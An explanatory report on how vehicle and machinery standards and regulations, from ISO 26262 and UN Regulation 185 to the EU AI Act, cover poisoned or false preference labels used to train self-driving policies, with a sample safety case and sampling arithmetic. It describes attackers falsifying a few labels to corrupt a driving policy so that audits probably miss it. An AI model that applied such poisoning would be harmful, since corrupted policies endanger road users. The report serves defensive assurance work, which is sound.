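A standard from a body such as ISO is voluntary unless a law or a customer's contract makes it compulsory. A company can change its own practices, such as Waymo's safety review before each release, and they don't bind other companies. Most detailed requirements for training data are in voluntary standards, while binding rules are more general.

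### Is a corrupted reward a fault?

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for vehicle electronics and software, covers hazards caused by malfunctions, such as a brake controller that stops responding. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could injure someone, how often the situation occurs and how easily the people involved could avoid harm. They combine these ratings into a grade from A to D, with D the strictest. A car with a corrupted reward may have no malfunction in this sense, because its computer runs the trained policy as designed.

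ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise without a fault, for example when a camera works properly but can't see a pedestrian in low sun. The edition published by ISO (2022) covers all levels of driving automation and the period after release. Honest labelling mistakes fall under this standard because the policy then learns from a flawed measure of good driving. But ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats, so deliberate poisoning belongs under ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021). Manufacturers use it to analyse threats, agree on suppliers' responsibilities and plan their response to incidents. A thorough threat analysis would include the labelling platform, although the standard doesn't single out preference labels.

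The same flipped label therefore falls under one standard if the rater misclicked and under another if the rater took a bribe, so developers should include false labels in the analysis for each standard.

The closest match is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), which extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI. (A PAS, or publicly available specification, can be published faster than a full ISO standard.) *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, a guide by Hawkins (2025), lists its data requirements. The developer must define how it gathers, checks and maintains each data set, analyse which flaws in the data could violate a safety requirement, and specify countermeasures. An assessor could reasonably ask for an analysis of false preference labels, although neither the standard's table of contents nor the requirements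 Hawkins lists mention poisoning.

The draft published by ISO has an annex whose example safety argument is for supervised learning, where each training item has a correct answer. The draft also has short annex sections on "robust learning" and "alignment of intention". A developer who trains on preferences would have to adapt the example.

UL 4600 is a voluntary standard for autonomous products. Its central requirement is a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the product is acceptably safe. The standard covers machine-learned components, so the safety case has to address how they were trained.

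### UN rules on cybersecurity and updates

Two UN regulations already bind carmakers in the countries that apply them, including EU members. Regulation 155 requires a certified system for managing cybersecurity, including risks from suppliers and service providers. Its list of threats includes software that is manipulated before an update, even if the update process itself is secure. The regulation doesn't mention training labels, but an assessor could use it to ask how the carmaker controls a labelling contractor.

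Regulation 156, which covers software updates, requires the manufacturer to track software versions and determine whether an update affects anything the authority has approved. A UN working paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, treats a retrained model as a new version that the manufacturer must validate again before a controlled update. Retraining a model on new preference labels would therefore lead to new checks of the resulting software, but not necessarily of the labels.

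### The new UN rules for automated driving

On 24 June 2026, countries in the UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated vehicles (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026). The rules come in two texts because they fall under two treaties. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that recognise one another's type approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 is for a group that includes the US and China, and it binds manufacturers only after a country puts it into national law.

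Regulation 185 will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object. The United Nations (2026) notified them on 30 July, and they have six months from then to object. The EU already has its own type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles, in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). China is preparing mandatory national standards based on the global technical regulation, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026).

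The global text requires a safety management system, a safety case for the entire driving task, testing in simulation and on tracks and roads, and monitoring after release (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). Auditors must examine the management system, and simulators must meet credibility criteria (UN News, 2026). Japan's representative told the forum that both texts rely more on these elements than on tests with fixed pass marks, according to the session report on GlobalAutoRegs. The general benchmark is a "competent and careful human driver", and draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs leaves manufacturers to explain how they apply it.

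An assessor has plenty of room to ask about rewards. If a manufacturer argues that its car passes cyclists safely because raters preferred wide passes, the assessor can ask who the raters were and what would happen if some of them lied. But these questions aren't on any checklist, so an assessor might not think to ask them.

GlobalAutoRegs' *AI* (2025) reports that the UK and Germany warned in 2025 that approval authorities lacked a frame of reference for auditing AI development. The forum set up a working group, whose April 2026 catalogue of 23 AI risks includes data poisoning, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The UK proposed adding poor control of AI suppliers and a lack of independence between the people who develop a system and those who verify it. Both would be relevant to preference labels. The catalogue feeds into a draft reference document, and the group plans to submit a formal version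 in June 2027, according to its GlobalAutoRegs entry. The document will bind manufacturers only if countries turn it into regulation.

Delegates disagree over how closely an assessor should examine the AI itself. In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed auditing how a company manages its data, training and updates, partly to avoid a new approval for every model update. Japan raised concerns about systems in which a single model handles everything from perception to decisions, because investigators may be unable to reconstruct why such a system acted as it did. GlobalAutoRegs summarises both papers. Under the Dutch proposal, an auditor could confirm that a company caps each rater's influence but might never examine a particular update trained on false labels.

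A UK paper in the same collection considers approving the driving system separately from the vehicle, and warns that suppliers might withhold information. If a supplier trained the policy, the carmaker applying for approval may never have seen the preference labels.

### US federal requirements

US federal vehicle standards mostly concern hardware. In June 2026 the road-safety regulator, NHTSA, was dropping its requirement for a manual brake pedal in fully automated vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *NHTSA Dropping Manual Brake Pedal Requirement for Fully Automated Vehicles* (2026). A month later, Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported that the government was working on requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road. NHTSA also plans to ask the public how to assess driving competence with objective, repeatable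 tests. None of this appears to have produced a binding requirement for training data or rewards.

NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the guidance may include chapters on safety cases and validation, and the public can comment until 31 July 2027. Each country decides whether to incorporate all or part of the global regulation, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

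A car's reward function does not need federal approval before the car goes on sale. If NHTSA later suspects a safety defect, it can demand records and order a recall. A developer with no record of where its preference data came from would have trouble meeting that demand.

### Robots

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 requires a cyber threat assessment, so an assessor can ask who can change an industrial robot's speed limit. The standard focuses on the robot's safety functions and has no specific requirements for preference labels.

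The EU Machinery Regulation is binding law and is due to apply from 20 January 2027. It requires manufacturers to protect software and data critical to a machine's compliance against accidental or deliberate corruption. This requirement may not cover preference labels, which stay on the developer's computers while the robot receives only the trained policy. The regulation also requires machines with "self-evolving" behaviour to stay within their defined task and movement space.

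An independent body must assess self-evolving machine-learning systems that perform safety functions. A developer could argue that a policy stops evolving once training ends, or that a policy behind a separate speed monitor performs no safety function. If the assessor accepts either argument, this rule doesn't require an independent body to examine the policy.

### The EU AI Act

Article 10 of the AI Act covers how developers of high-risk systems collect, label and clean their training data, which should be as free of errors as possible for the intended purpose. Article 15 requires robustness and cybersecurity, including measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. Preference labels are training data, so an assessor could apply both articles to them, although neither mentions rewards.

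These articles, however, don't apply directly to cars. The Act puts vehicles in a separate list (Annex I, Section B), and the European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes future vehicle rules. Until it does, a carmaker has no direct obligation under Article 15.

The law for machinery has just changed with the amendments known as the Digital Omnibus, which are now in force, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). KAN, a German body that represents occupational safety in standardisation, explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI* that requirements for high-risk AI in machinery will in future appear only in the Machinery Regulation, and that the Commission has to write them. It is therefore not yet known whether they will mention poisoning.

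The amendments also postponed the Act's high-risk rules. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that remain in Annex I, Section A. Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, must comply from 2 December 2027.

### Which texts cover poisoning

"By implication" means that an assessor could reasonably apply a general requirement to false labels, though the text isn't specifically about them.

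| Text | Status in December 2026 | Training-data poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 10 and 15 | Law, with high-risk product rules from August 2028; not directly applicable to cars | Mentioned in Article 15 |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Law, due to apply from January 2027 | By implication, at most |
| UN Regulation 155 | Binding type approval | By implication, through supplier risks |
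| UN Regulation 156 | Binding type approval | Silent, but covers software updates after retraining |
| UN Regulation 185 | Expected in force from January 2027 | By implication, through the safety case |
| UN reference document on AI | Draft guidance | Mentioned |
| US federal vehicle standards | Law | Silent |
| ISO 26262 | Voluntary | Silent |
| ISO 21448 | Voluntary | Honest errors by implication; attacks excluded |
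| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary | By implication, through data requirements |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Voluntary | By implication, through threat analysis |
| UL 4600 | Voluntary | By implication, through the safety case |
| ISO 10218:2025 | Voluntary | Silent about labels; covers tampering with safety settings |

Security bodies have addressed data poisoning more explicitly than most vehicle regulators. Germany's federal cybersecurity office, BSI, lists it as a threat to automated driving and considers it more likely when developers use data or pre-trained models from outside sources. The European standards organisation ETSI also covers it in *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Problem Statement* (2025). Both documents are informative and set no requirements.

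### How a safety case treats ordinary labels

Hawkins works through a safety argument for a system that recognises stop signs. It starts with how many signs a car may miss in 1,000 miles of driving. Hawkins uses that limit to derive a requirement to detect a sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres, then a minimum score for the neural network, and then requirements for the data. For example, the box an annotator draws must contain the entire sign, even if a branch hides part of it. Annotators receive training before they start, someone checks a random sample of their boxes, and different people assemble the data for the final verification.

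Much of this carries over to preference labels, but the sample check is weaker for them because they have no gold standard. Random samples can also miss a small attack. Suppose an attacker has falsified five of the 479 rated frames in Waymo's *WOD-E2E*, and an auditor checks 50 at random. The chance that the sample contains none of the five is

(429/479) × (428/478) × (427/477) × (426/476) × (425/475) = 57%

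Even an auditor who recognised every false rating on sight would probably miss this attack.

### A sample safety case

The claim is that corrupted preference labels cannot cause an unacceptable collision risk. To make it testable, suppose that "unacceptable" means more than one collision per 10 million km, and that the car has a safety filter. (All the numbers in this example are illustrative.) The collision rate is then at most

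q × m + u

Here q is the rate at which the corrupted policy proposes actions that would cause a collision if the filter didn't block them, and m is the share of those proposals that the filter lets through. The rate of collisions from actions that the filter's rules allow, such as braking for no reason in front of a lorry, is u.

The calculation assumes that someone has already corrupted the labels. There is no good estimate of how likely an attack is, so the safety case shouldn't rely on attacks being rare. The calculation also assumes no reduction in risk from label audits, because nobody has measured how often they catch poisoned driving preferences.

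Suppose the developer allots half of the allowed risk to each term, or one collision per 20 million km. If the corrupted policy makes one dangerous proposal every 1,000 km, the filter may miss at most one in 20,000. To show this with 95% confidence, the developer needs about 60,000 independent dangerous proposals without a miss. To show that u is within its limit with the same confidence, the developer needs about 60 million km without a collision from a permitted action. If each limit holds with 95% confidence, both hold together with at least 90% confidence.

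| Sub-claim | Evidence it needs | What current methods can't supply |
|---|---|---|
| The developer knows every source of preference labels | An inventory and a provenance record | The origin of labels in many public data sets |
| An attacker can falsify at most K labels for any one manoeuvre | Caps on each rater, identity checks, signed files and security tests of the labelling platform | Proof that raters aren't colluding |
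| With K false labels, the policy makes at most q dangerous proposals per km | Policies deliberately trained on K false labels, using several kinds of attack | A useful limit for attacks that nobody has tried on a large neural network |
| The filter misses at most a share m of those proposals | 60,000 varied tests, including sensor errors and wet roads | Assurance that the tests represent every road the car will use |
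| The labels can't affect the filter | A review of the filter's data, software and sensors | Proof of independence if the filter and policy share a perception model |
| Permitted actions cause at most u collisions per km | Closed-loop simulation and road driving | Enough evidence about rare triggers, or simulated drivers who are known to react like real ones |
| The limits stay valid after each update | Repeated tests, monitoring by manoeuvre and a tested way to roll back | A quick way to repeat 60 million km of driving |

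The third row is the weakest because a cleverer attack than the ones tested might do more damage with the same K labels, and the mathematical guarantees described earlier are far too loose to rule that out. The developer could instead assume a much larger q, but the filter would then have to meet a stricter requirement. At one dangerous proposal per km, it could miss only one in 20 million.

The last row also requires a way to detect danger before a crash. European Commission researchers tested warning measures on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. According to the summary on GlobalAutoRegs, the best measure, based on the distance to the vehicle ahead, scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The equivalent for a cyclist would be clearance while passing, which the summary doesn't mention.

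A developer can defensibly claim that, in the conditions it tested, the collision rate stays below the limit with up to K false labels chosen by the attacks it tested. This evidence doesn't support the broader claim that K false labels cannot push the rate above the limit. An assessor should insist on the narrower wording because it makes clear that the evidence doesn't cover untested attacks.

### Does the learned part need certification?

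One view is that this work on labels is unnecessary if an independently certified safety function prevents the harm. The assessor can then concentrate on that function's sensors, software and brakes.

Existing standards support this view. ISO 26262 allows engineers to divide a safety requirement between independent parts. If a hazard has grade D, they can assign the full grade D requirement to a separate checker and no safety grade to the planner it checks. ISO/PAS 8800 applies only if the AI has safety requirements. If all of them are assigned to the checker, the standard's data requirements no longer apply to the planner's preference labels.

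The opposing view is that the assessor must also examine the learned part, because a machine can cause harm even when the safety function works correctly. Hawkins limits falsely detected stop signs as well as missed ones, because needless stops can cause rear-end crashes. UN Regulation 185 also requires a safety case for the entire driving task, and a filter that only prevents certain collisions doesn't perform that task.

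The checker's independence can also fail. ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI used as a safety mechanism, so it applies to a checker that is a neural network. The same questions about training data would arise for Waymo's AI-based validation layer. Kushwaha and Biron's results also suggest that a checker tested only with well-behaved policies may be less reliable with a corrupted one.

An assessor can resolve much of the disagreement by imagining the machine running the worst possible policy. If the machine would still be acceptably safe, its reward doesn't matter for certification. A weak robot arm with a soft gripper could pass this test when handling foam blocks, and auditing its preference labels for safety would then waste money. The same arm would fail if it handled bleach and drinking glasses.

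A car on a public road would also fail, because the worst policy could brake at random in traffic or stop on a level crossing. A certified filter would still reduce the assessor's work, because the filter's own tests would cover the harms it reliably prevents. For the remaining harms, the assessor needs evidence about the policy, including who supplied its preference labels and how it drives when some of those labels are false.
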